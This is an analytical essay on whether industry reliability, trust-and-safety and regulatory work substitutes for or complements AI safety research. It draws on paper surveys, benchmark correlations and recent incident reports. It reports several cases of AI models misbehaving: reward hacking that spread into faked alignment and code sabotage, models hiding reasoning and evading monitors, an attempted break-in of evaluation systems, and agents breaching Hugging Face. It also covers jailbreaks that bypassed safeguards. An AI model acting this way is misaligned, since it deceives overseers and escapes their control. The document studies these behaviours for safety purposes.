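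Christiano suspected that the real disagreement was about which faults in AI systems to worry about. He described robustness research as the attempt to make sure that a system keeps some property when developers can test for it only during training. A company can test whether a system answers medical questions correctly, but nobody has a dependable test for whether it is trying to deceive anyone, and a method for keeping a system honest is of limited use until such a test exists. Christiano pointed out that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem in training. Those people should value robustness highly, while someone who worries more about faults that stay hidden during training should value it less.

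Critch did think robustness was worth learning about. He asked how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it was safe the first 1,000 times, in a controlled setting. After a thousand trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For even a 55% chance of no disaster in a million independent uses, the failure rate has to be below about 0.6 in a million, 5,000 times lower. A company can sell many products with the higher failure rate, so it would need some reason other than ordinary sales to aim for the lower one.

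### What the leading companies study

Knowing what companies have worked on makes it easier to judge arguments about their incentives. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best, which gave nine approaches. They added two more that academics and non-profits were exploring but for which they found no company papers.

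They also asked how much each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. The last column of the table summarizes their answers.

| Approach | Papers | Share | Companies' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train on people's judgments) | 31 | 39% | Strong for methods that already make chatbots more helpful, weak for speculative ones |
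| Mechanistic interpretability (turning a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand) | 19 | 24% | Indirect: may help in designing models and meeting rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Strong: opens up uses where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% | Strong, but with a temptation to make the tests easy |
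| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Weak: a cure might make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Strong: customers want accurate answers |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | 3% | Weak: the payoff is distant |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Moderate: also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (building small misaligned models in order to study them) | 1 | 1% | Weak: could bring bad publicity, regulation or legal liability |
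| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Mixed: useful, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) | 0 | 0% | Mostly weak, though it could let companies use models they don't trust |

Four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. In three of them, at least part of the work obviously benefits the company doing it. Interpretability is the exception, and Anthropic alone wrote 12 of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than commercial incentives in general.

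A count of company papers is an imperfect guide to whether industry reliability work substitutes for safety research, because it mixes work by members of the safety community with work done for customers. If a company has published 12 interpretability papers because its founders worry about catastrophe, that count is little evidence of what an ordinary company would do under commercial pressure.

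The categories are also broad. The "enhancing human feedback" category includes both RLHF, which companies use on products, and debate, which is mostly not ready for use. The survey predicted that companies would concentrate on the methods with quicker returns. A researcher working on debate therefore shouldn't conclude from the 39% that companies are already covering it.

Other figures are probably too low. Companies may keep robustness research to themselves, since publishing a defence can help attackers. The search also missed relevant DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems, because some papers had a first author from elsewhere or lacked the right words in the title. So the zero for multi-agent safety doesn't mean companies did nothing about it.

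### Which gaps companies have filled

Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside funding. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The prediction about control looks right. Companies had published no papers on it as of mid-2024, but at least its simpler forms are now part of ordinary practice. The best-known early paper on control, by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and others, proposed that a weaker model that developers trust should screen a stronger model's code and flag anything suspicious. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it was typical by December 2026 to have one leading AI agent monitor another. OpenAI has also published research on what makes its models easier or harder to oversee.

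A community researcher would have been wrong to infer from the zero in the 2024 table that companies would continue to neglect control. The survey had suggested that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. The lack of company papers partly reflected how new the idea was.

Anthropic has also continued to build model organisms, including in the reward-hacking experiment discussed below. This is only weak evidence against the predicted gap, because the survey forecast that Anthropic would continue despite incentives against it. Finding out whether companies have taken up multi-agent safety and safety by design would require a new count of papers. Areas with few company papers don't always lack funding. When the survey came out, the British government's research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to one form of safety by design.

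### What a wider count finds

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. Companies produced 383 of these and universities 795.

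They found that company research increasingly concentrates on work done before release, mainly alignment and testing. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects of AI products, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion.

The breakdown by topic shows where customers' interests have some influence on company research. After adjusting for shared authorship, the universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies. The two groups were nearly level on accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, with 28 university papers and 24 company papers. The universities led by 53 to 9 on medical uses and by 53 to 8 on misinformation. The companies' share of the papers was therefore larger on faults that bother paying customers than on harm to other people. These counts are approximate because they come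 from keyword searches of titles and abstracts.

Strauss and colleagues regard companies' concentration on pre-release research as a failing, and blame it partly on commercial incentives and partly on a preoccupation with existential risk. But this concentration also makes company research more likely to substitute for the safety community's work, because alignment and testing are much closer to that work than studying medical errors is. Published company research probably has a higher relevance factor than the work of the engineers who maintain the products, though some of the research is done by community members whom the companies employ.

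The same survey also points to a complement to outside research. Companies have records of how people use their models, how the models fail and which safeguards work, but they mostly keep these private. Outside researchers see only fragments, such as incidents that reach the press. If companies shared the records, each engineer who logs failures would make outside research more productive. While the records stay private, that logging helps people outside the company much less.

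### Which safety scores improve without safety work

Some properties that people call safety may improve simply because companies build more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 26 chat models. It gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. That score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those tests.

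They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Here are some of the results:

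| Safety property | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

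Around half of the safety tests largely measured general ability. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability progress as safety progress "safetywashing", and these tests make it easy to do, even unintentionally.

For the properties in the first three rows, ordinary commercial progress is close to a full substitute for community work. A researcher may spend two years raising scores on TruthfulQA when the next generation of models would have raised them anyway. Ren and colleagues similarly advise working on problems that will persist as models grow.

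In the last two rows, by contrast, more capable models tended to give users the answers they wanted to hear and to contain more knowledge about weapons. If greater capability causes these problems, capability research gives the people working on them more to do, which makes it a harmful complement to their work.

The way a test is scored can change whether industry work appears to substitute for safety research. Calibration means that a model is confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that leaves out accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. A company could therefore report big gains on the Brier score without having worked on calibration.

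These results cover only a few dozen models from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across models can reflect how particular companies trained them. The results also capture only the progress that comes with greater general ability. A low correlation means that greater ability alone won't solve a problem, but companies may still solve it by working on it directly. Jailbreak resistance, for example, didn't rise with capability in this data, yet AISI's testers later found it much improved, presumably because companies worked on it deliberately.

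Ren and colleagues' argument is weaker for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They put two sets of difficult questions under this heading, found correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%, and concluded that much oversight research repackages work on capability. But researchers use such questions to test whether a person can get correct answers from a more knowledgeable model, and the model's own score is little evidence of that. *Safetywashing* replies that researchers tend to forget such distinctions once a test becomes popular, and that people already use "scalable oversight" for work that mainly improves mathematics scores. That is a fair warning about the label, but it doesn't show that the original research is redundant.

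The study provides the least evidence about misalignment. It excluded areas without well-established tests, such as transparency and the detection of trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. It would be most useful to know whether commercial progress helps in those areas.

### When cheating is more than a bug

Reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating on a task, is a better test of whether reliability work carries over to misalignment, because it is plainly a reliability problem and may also be a sign of misalignment. A programmer who asks an AI system to fix some software doesn't want it to tamper with the tests so that the software appears to work.

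When AISI was testing a model's hacking skills, the model's habit of cheating, which would merely irritate a customer, led to an attempted break-in. One of the tests was impossible to pass because it had been set up incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

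*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examines how cheating and misalignment are connected. Researchers at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things it had not been trained to do, such as reasoning about malicious goals, cooperating with people who had harmful aims, pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage code.

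The researchers next applied ordinary safety training, using the sort of prompts people type into a chatbot. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. So the training had removed the problem only in the setting where most customers would notice it. Delaney and colleagues describe a similar finding from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and others, in which models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

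Three remedies did work: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in the safety training, and, most surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model given that permission still learned to cheat, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned.

These results make it hard to give a single answer about reliability work. A company that closes off opportunities to cheat only because it wants better programming tools may also prevent misalignment, in which case its engineers substitute for community researchers. But training a model to be pleasant in chat may leave misalignment in place and make it harder to find, which gives the researchers who look for it more to do. The last remedy did not stop the cheating, so a model can be unreliable in this way without being misaligned more broadly.

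The researchers told the model about the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. It is still better evidence than an argument from incentives, because the researchers changed the training and measured what followed.

### Monitors that catch mistakes and monitors that catch evasion

Companies that sell AI agents need to know what the agents are doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that effective monitoring can detect. A company can use the same monitor to check for mistakes, which are a reliability problem, and for an agent pursuing a strategy of its own, which may be a sign of misalignment.

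Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their model-building decisions would affect it. Outsiders can measure whether a model's written reasoning is informative, but only the developer can decide to train the next model differently.

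In May 2026 AISI published a report on how oversight might get harder, drawing on 25 expert interviews, and summarised it in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* AISI's tests of new models since then suggest that oversight has begun to get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

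*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

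When researchers told models to escape weak simulated enclosures, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The results on leaving things out come from tests with explicit instructions, so they show what models can do, not how often they do it in normal use.

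Ordinary commercial progress seems to be one reason models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models' basic training improves, they get better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to their design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI concludes that this monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent, although it calls its measures imperfect.

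Customers want models that solve harder problems, and building them makes a model's written reasoning less useful to the safety community, which relies on it for oversight. This can happen even if no company neglects safety. Research on reading written reasoning may lose value because there will be less in the text to find, and research on other ways of overseeing a model should gain value for the same reason.

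A monitor built for reliability is designed to catch mistakes that the model isn't trying to hide. It could catch 99% of these and still miss most deliberate evasion, and its good record would give the company false confidence. Someone has to test the monitor against a model that is trying to evade it, and this testing does the most good at a company that already runs monitors and will fix them.

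### Sorting the tasks

Whether a reliability task is a substitute depends on which community work you compare it with. The table gives two examples of each relationship.

| Company's task | Community's task | Relationship | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking jailbreaks | Preventing misuse | Substitute | The same safeguards stop the same attacks |
| Removing chances to cheat in training | Preventing misalignment that grows out of cheating | Substitute | In Anthropic's experiment, stopping the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment |
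| Keeping behaviour stable in new conditions | Testing whether a system has the right aims | Complement | Safety needs a way to recognise the right aims and a way to preserve them |
| Running monitors on AI agents | Testing monitors against deliberate evasion | Complement | A test helps only if somebody runs the monitor and repairs it |
| Cutting made-up facts | Detecting deliberate deception | Shared label | A model can know the right answer and still give a false one |
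| Patching faults in one product | Aligning much more capable systems | Shared label | The patches don't carry over |

Some of these could change. Methods for finding out what a model knows but doesn't say would reduce made-up facts and help detect deception. If companies start using them on products, the work in the fifth row becomes a substitute. Delaney and colleagues thought most companies would find this research too theoretical, but that the same sort of obstacle might not last if the technical results were good.

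Industry work to prevent misuse is the clearest substitute for safety research, though an incomplete one. AISI found that safeguards still vary between companies, so a community researcher might do more good by helping the company with the weakest safeguards than by adding to the defences of the strongest.

How we sort outside work can change a career decision even when the total amount of that work stays the same. Suppose 20 community researchers work on jailbreaks and 80 on detecting deception, and companies then assign 300 engineers to jailbreaks and 600 to reducing made-up facts. If we count everyone together, the total rises from 100 people to 1,000, so with logarithmic returns the next researcher in either area seems worth a tenth as much as before.

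The answer is different if we count people by task. The number working on jailbreaks has grown from 20 to 320, so the next person to join them does a sixteenth as much good as before, while the next person to work on deception does as much good as ever. If the two problems are equally important and equally easy to make progress on, the original 20 jailbreak researchers could all switch to deception, and the next recruit would still do three times as much good there as on jailbreaks.

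## What trust-and-safety teams do and do not cover

Trust-and-safety teams, the staff who keep people from misusing a company's product, do much of the work of stopping jailbreaks. They write the rules for users, look for accounts that break them and ban the ones they find. They also filter harmful content, protect children and answer reports of abuse.

Trust-and-safety teams have a large workload. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received about 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans. The total is a poor measure of how much danger the bans averted, because a ban can follow anything from writing malware to using Claude models in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer them.

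### From online auctions to chatbots

Trust and safety became a discipline in the early 2000s at companies like eBay and Yahoo, according to Tech Policy Press, and grew into a huge operation with social media. TSPA, the field's professional association, explains in its *Introduction to Trust & Safety* that the first teams dealt with fraud, spam and phishing. Guarna (2026) argues in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”* that eBay's version arose from corporate pressures as it went from startup to public company.

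Trust-and-safety work is clearly outside work, since companies did it for commercial reasons long before anyone worried about chatbots. They can also cut it for commercial reasons. Knittel and Menking write in *Bridging Theory & Practice* that by 2023 platforms were laying off entire teams, for example after Elon Musk bought Twitter.

AI companies have hired people from trust and safety. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who leads its investigations of misuse, previously built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. But while social media moderators decide what to do with other people's posts, Anthropic's equivalent, the Safeguards team, also influences how the company trains its models, as Anthropic described in 2025, so it can affect what the models write.

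Little is publicly known about the size of these teams. Anthropic named ten people when it launched a research group within this area, but the enforcement organisation around it is larger. Olson's count of 373 safety staff at four companies doesn't separate moderators from alignment researchers.

### Filters and bans against dangerous misuse

Part of the safety community works to stop people from using AI to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and companies now put a great deal of effort into the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes several layers of defence. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier, a small model that sorts text by type, picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower one then judges the answer and can block it. People who keep trying may lose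 their accounts.

The card reports tests by OpenAI and by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The table compares Astra with its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: high-risk biology attacks refused | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| OpenAI: cyber attacks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

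For its own tests, OpenAI turned off the filters and used prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The older model therefore looks worse than it would in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so memorised attacks can't explain the whole improvement.

SecureBio's tests of Astra with safeguards on are a better guide to how much work remains. The share of harmful requests that got through fell by half but was still 17%. Some of the answers may have been fairly harmless, because SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in risk.

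A community researcher who builds another filter for OpenAI is competing with a large operation. One part of OpenAI's automated attack testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. Filter-building at the leading companies is a strong substitute for the community's work.

In-house teams are less of a substitute for outside work when it comes to finding holes in the filters, because outsiders keep finding holes that the company missed. AISI's testers found a general method that bypassed the cyber safeguards of the earlier GPT-5.5 on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Outside testing also depends on access from the company. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and let AISI read the reasoning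 of OpenAI's monitoring models.

### What gets past the filters

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how safeguards fared against determined people in operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are evidence of how safeguards fail but not of how often they fail.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers also programmed the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

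Another researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu, could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic thinks this help was mostly clerical.

A filter's value depends on the best model a user can still reach. If a rival's model is almost as capable and answers the questions that the filter blocks, improving the filter at the most careful company achieves very little. This strengthens the case for helping the company with the weakest safeguards.

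Filters also have trouble catching requests that look innocent. One Iranian operation asked Claude for help with malware and phishing. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks across several sessions.

Two other cases involved redesigning toxins and venoms, and Anthropic's filter allowed most of this work by design. The filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, while this research could have led to painkillers as easily as to poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably detect intent and that the company needs to check who its users are. OpenAI already runs an access programme for vetted biology organisations, so companies are starting to vet users too.

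### What investigators can give alignment researchers

Researchers who study misalignment often have to create it themselves, whereas trust-and-safety investigators come across real cases while looking for something else.

In April 2026, an Anthropic fraud investigation found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. Over two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. An investigator can close the case by banning the studio, but the ban doesn't explain why the model carried on after recognising the harm, which an alignment researcher would want to know.

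Records of ordinary work are also useful. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

Large numbers of records can also reveal rare behaviour that a laboratory test would miss. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and found none at the highest severity level. If the monitor missed nothing, zero cases in even 10 million runs would put the rate of such cases below about 3 in 10 million.

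However, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. The records therefore complement research on what monitors miss, as do records from monitors built for reliability.

Trust-and-safety staff can also act on what researchers find. OpenAI's internal misalignment monitor alerts people who can stop a model's work. At Anthropic, the safeguards research group works closely with the enforcement organisation, partly to spot early signs of misalignment and get quick feedback on whether its methods work.

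The best-documented example of a company using investigations this way concerns misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Researchers rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Anthropic used the findings to design safeguards that detect activities such as writing malware and stealing data in bulk.

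No comparable public count exists for misalignment. Nobody outside these companies knows how many cases investigators pass to alignment researchers, or how often a model changes as a result. The argument that trust-and-safety work and alignment research are complements is strong, but it rests on a handful of examples. It also applies mainly to researchers inside the companies, since outsiders rarely see the records.

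### Offensive and sexual content

Much of what moderators do has very little to do with misalignment. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse in the United States. Of these, 12,614 came from software that calculates a short code, called a hash, for each uploaded image and looks for a match in a database of known abuse material.

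Matching images to a list protects children and would be worth doing even if AI posed no other danger, but it can't reveal what a model is trying to do. Anthropic could do ten times as much of it without changing the value of the next misalignment researcher. The same goes for filtering out erotic stories and hateful pictures, because a model could obey every rule about sex and swearing while deceiving its developers.

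A few topics are harder to classify. OpenAI tests how Astra treats users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it, the cause may be training that rewarded pleasing people. Finding out whether it is would be misalignment research. Reminding the teenager to take a break is sensible product design, but it does not address the cause.

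### Whether the same safeguards cover every risk

People who work on these teams might object that the line between misuse and misalignment is artificial, because the same classifiers, staff and emergency procedures deal with both. There is good evidence for part of this, namely that a filter that blocks hacking can work whether the idea came from a customer or from the model. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

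Some techniques carry over too. OpenAI uses classifiers that use patterns in a model's internal activity to catch harmful answers before the user sees them. A tool for detecting deception might work similarly. Engineers can train a classifier on plenty of examples of dangerous biology, but reliable examples of a model deceiving people unprompted are much harder to get.

OpenAI found that it needed a separate monitor for misalignment. Its misuse monitor starts by checking whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject, while the misalignment monitor checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond the user's instructions. If a customer asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the customer's photographs, nothing in the conversation concerns weapons or hacking, and whether the deletion was wrong depends on what the customer wanted.

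Anthropic's classifiers are also specialised. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company can run several at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm. Its Safeguards team tests how models handle topics covered by its usage rules, while other teams research possible future risks, such as AI systems doing AI research on their own.

The objection is strongest for staff and emergency procedures. Once a company has people on call who can stop a model, a new misalignment detector is easier to put to use. Sharing these resources makes the detector more valuable, but someone still has to invent it.

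### Whether visible harms take attention from hidden ones

Others worry that moderation takes up staff and leaders' time that should go to less visible dangers. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months, or about 2,200 a day. Companies get complaints from banned customers and from parents about what a chatbot told their child, but not about deception that nobody has noticed.

Suppose a company has 60 people working on moderation and 40 on misalignment, and it responds to a scandal about offensive content by moving 15 people from misalignment to moderation. With logarithmic returns, the next person to work on misalignment is worth 1.6 times as much as before, because only 25 are left. If the company instead responds by hiring 30 more people and assigns 10 of them to misalignment, the next person is worth a fifth less than before the scandal. So if moderation draws people away from misalignment,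 expanding it makes the community's work on misalignment more valuable, even though everyone is less safe.

OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face break-in is the best recent evidence on how leaders respond. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety rules in August 2026. OpenAI was responding both to the break-in and to its own conclusion that Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, and paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards.

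That response counts against the idea that companies notice only offensive content. But the misalignment was highly visible by then, and the worry is about problems that haven't yet embarrassed anyone. Even visible problems don't always get attention, since social media platforms cut whole trust-and-safety teams while users could still see plenty of abuse.

Better evidence would be a breakdown of staff and computing budgets for moderation, misuse and misalignment before and after a scandal. The leading AI companies don't publish one. OpenAI says only that its misalignment monitoring for Astra comes at "significant compute cost", without giving a figure or naming any work it gave up to do the monitoring.

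## Whether regulatory compliance replaces safety research or creates demand for it

AI companies also do safety work because the law requires it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to assess their most capable models for dangers such as loss of control. This work happens outside the safety research community, and companies will do more of it as more laws take effect. Its effect on the value of the community's research depends on what the law requires. A lawyer can write a required document, but a law that requires a reliable test for deception creates demand for research, because someone has to invent the test.

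### What the law requires in late 2026

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act fall on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are among the most capable and could seriously harm public health, safety or society as a whole. These companies can use the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must meet the Act's requirements another way. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

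California and New York have similar but weaker laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's. New York's is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

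| Duty | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Write a safety framework and send the regulator a report on each model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model | Almost the same as California |
| Test | Run state-of-the-art tests, usually with independent outsiders as well | Explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks and summarise the results | Almost the same as California |
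| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Reach a safety result | Release a model only if its risks are acceptable | None, beyond following the company's own framework | None, beyond following the company's own framework |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety result, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company must justify those criteria to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and leave a margin for error. SB 53 doesn't require companies to use outside testers, only to explain their approach to using them and disclose how much the testers were involved.

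Companies that follow the code have to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control. The code's description of loss of control mentions misalignment, deception and power-seeking, so it covers the AI safety community's central worry.

The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cyberattack by its model, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify. In California, an incident that kills or injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

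The US federal government has no comparable statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice. That June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement. Researchers can't develop better tests for a standard they haven't seen, so an undisclosed standard creates less demand for their work than a published rule would.

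### How each kind of duty affects research

A duty to test can make research more valuable. Under the code, companies must use test methods that are at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. If a researcher invents a better test for deception, companies that follow the code may have to adopt it.

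A law can have the same two effects as the company engineers in the earlier example of tests for hidden abilities. If it makes companies twice as likely to use a reliable test, it doubles the value of research on that test. But companies that must run a test also have a reason to develop it themselves, which leaves less for a research team to add. The law complements the team's work as long as the team still contributes more than half of what it would have without the law.

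The code also creates demand for people to run tests. Companies must let independent outsiders evaluate a new model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already passed or they can't find anyone qualified. If ten companies each released three models a year that needed outside tests for all four risks, there would be 120 evaluations a year. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so with teams of four the work would occupy about 44 people full time, or 7% of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count of the safety community.

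Companies can legally release models without outside tests if qualified evaluators are scarce, so training more evaluators makes the testing duty more effective. But some of those 44 people might otherwise have invented new tests, in which case routine compliance work would slow the research it depends on.

Documentation requirements are more likely to replace community work. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has drafted an *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. Companies can adapt it, so a second template would add little. Campaigners who urged companies to publish safety frameworks also have less to do now that California requires it.

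The code requires a company to tell the AI Office about the limits of its safeguards, for example if training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to spot. John Wentworth has a similar worry about training that hides faults. Outside researchers would find these reports useful too, but the public gets at most a summary, so the reports help regulators more.

The code helps outside researchers more by giving them access to models. After a company releases a model that isn't similar to one already judged safe, it has to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. Outsiders who have seen only fragments of what companies know could do better research with this access.

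Other duties are also called AI safety but involve different work from the community's. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that from December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to assess how those systems affect people's rights. Checking whether recruitment software treats women unfairly may prevent injustice, but it won't show whether a model is deceiving its developers.

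### Whether research makes laws possible

In 2020, Critch argued that technical research could reduce existential risk mainly by helping governments regulate AI. Researchers could anticipate what governments would want from developers, show that it was feasible, and supply it. He thought politicians often can't demand a solution until researchers have made some progress on it.

A commenter called Nisan applied this reasoning to alignment. Companies have an incentive to release carelessly aligned systems, but once better methods exist, governments can more easily demand that companies stop selling products that do things nobody wants.

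The wording of the EU code fits Critch's argument. It mentions sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and lists model organisms as one way to evaluate a model. Delaney and colleagues had found that companies had little commercial reason to build model organisms. The drafters could name both ideas because researchers had already developed them. This is evidence that research shaped the rules, though the EU might have regulated AI without it.

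Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of technology was holding back regulation. Makers of medical devices, including devices that contain AI, must document every step of development and quality assurance. A regulator audits the documents and can keep the product off the market. Holtman pointed out that governments could apply the same measures to other powerful AI systems without new techniques. He therefore gave lower priority to research on interpretability, fairness and accountability, at least as a way of reducing existential risk.

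California and New York have largely proved him right about what it takes to pass a law. Their laws mostly require documents and reports and penalize false statements, so legislators didn't have to wait for a breakthrough in interpretability.

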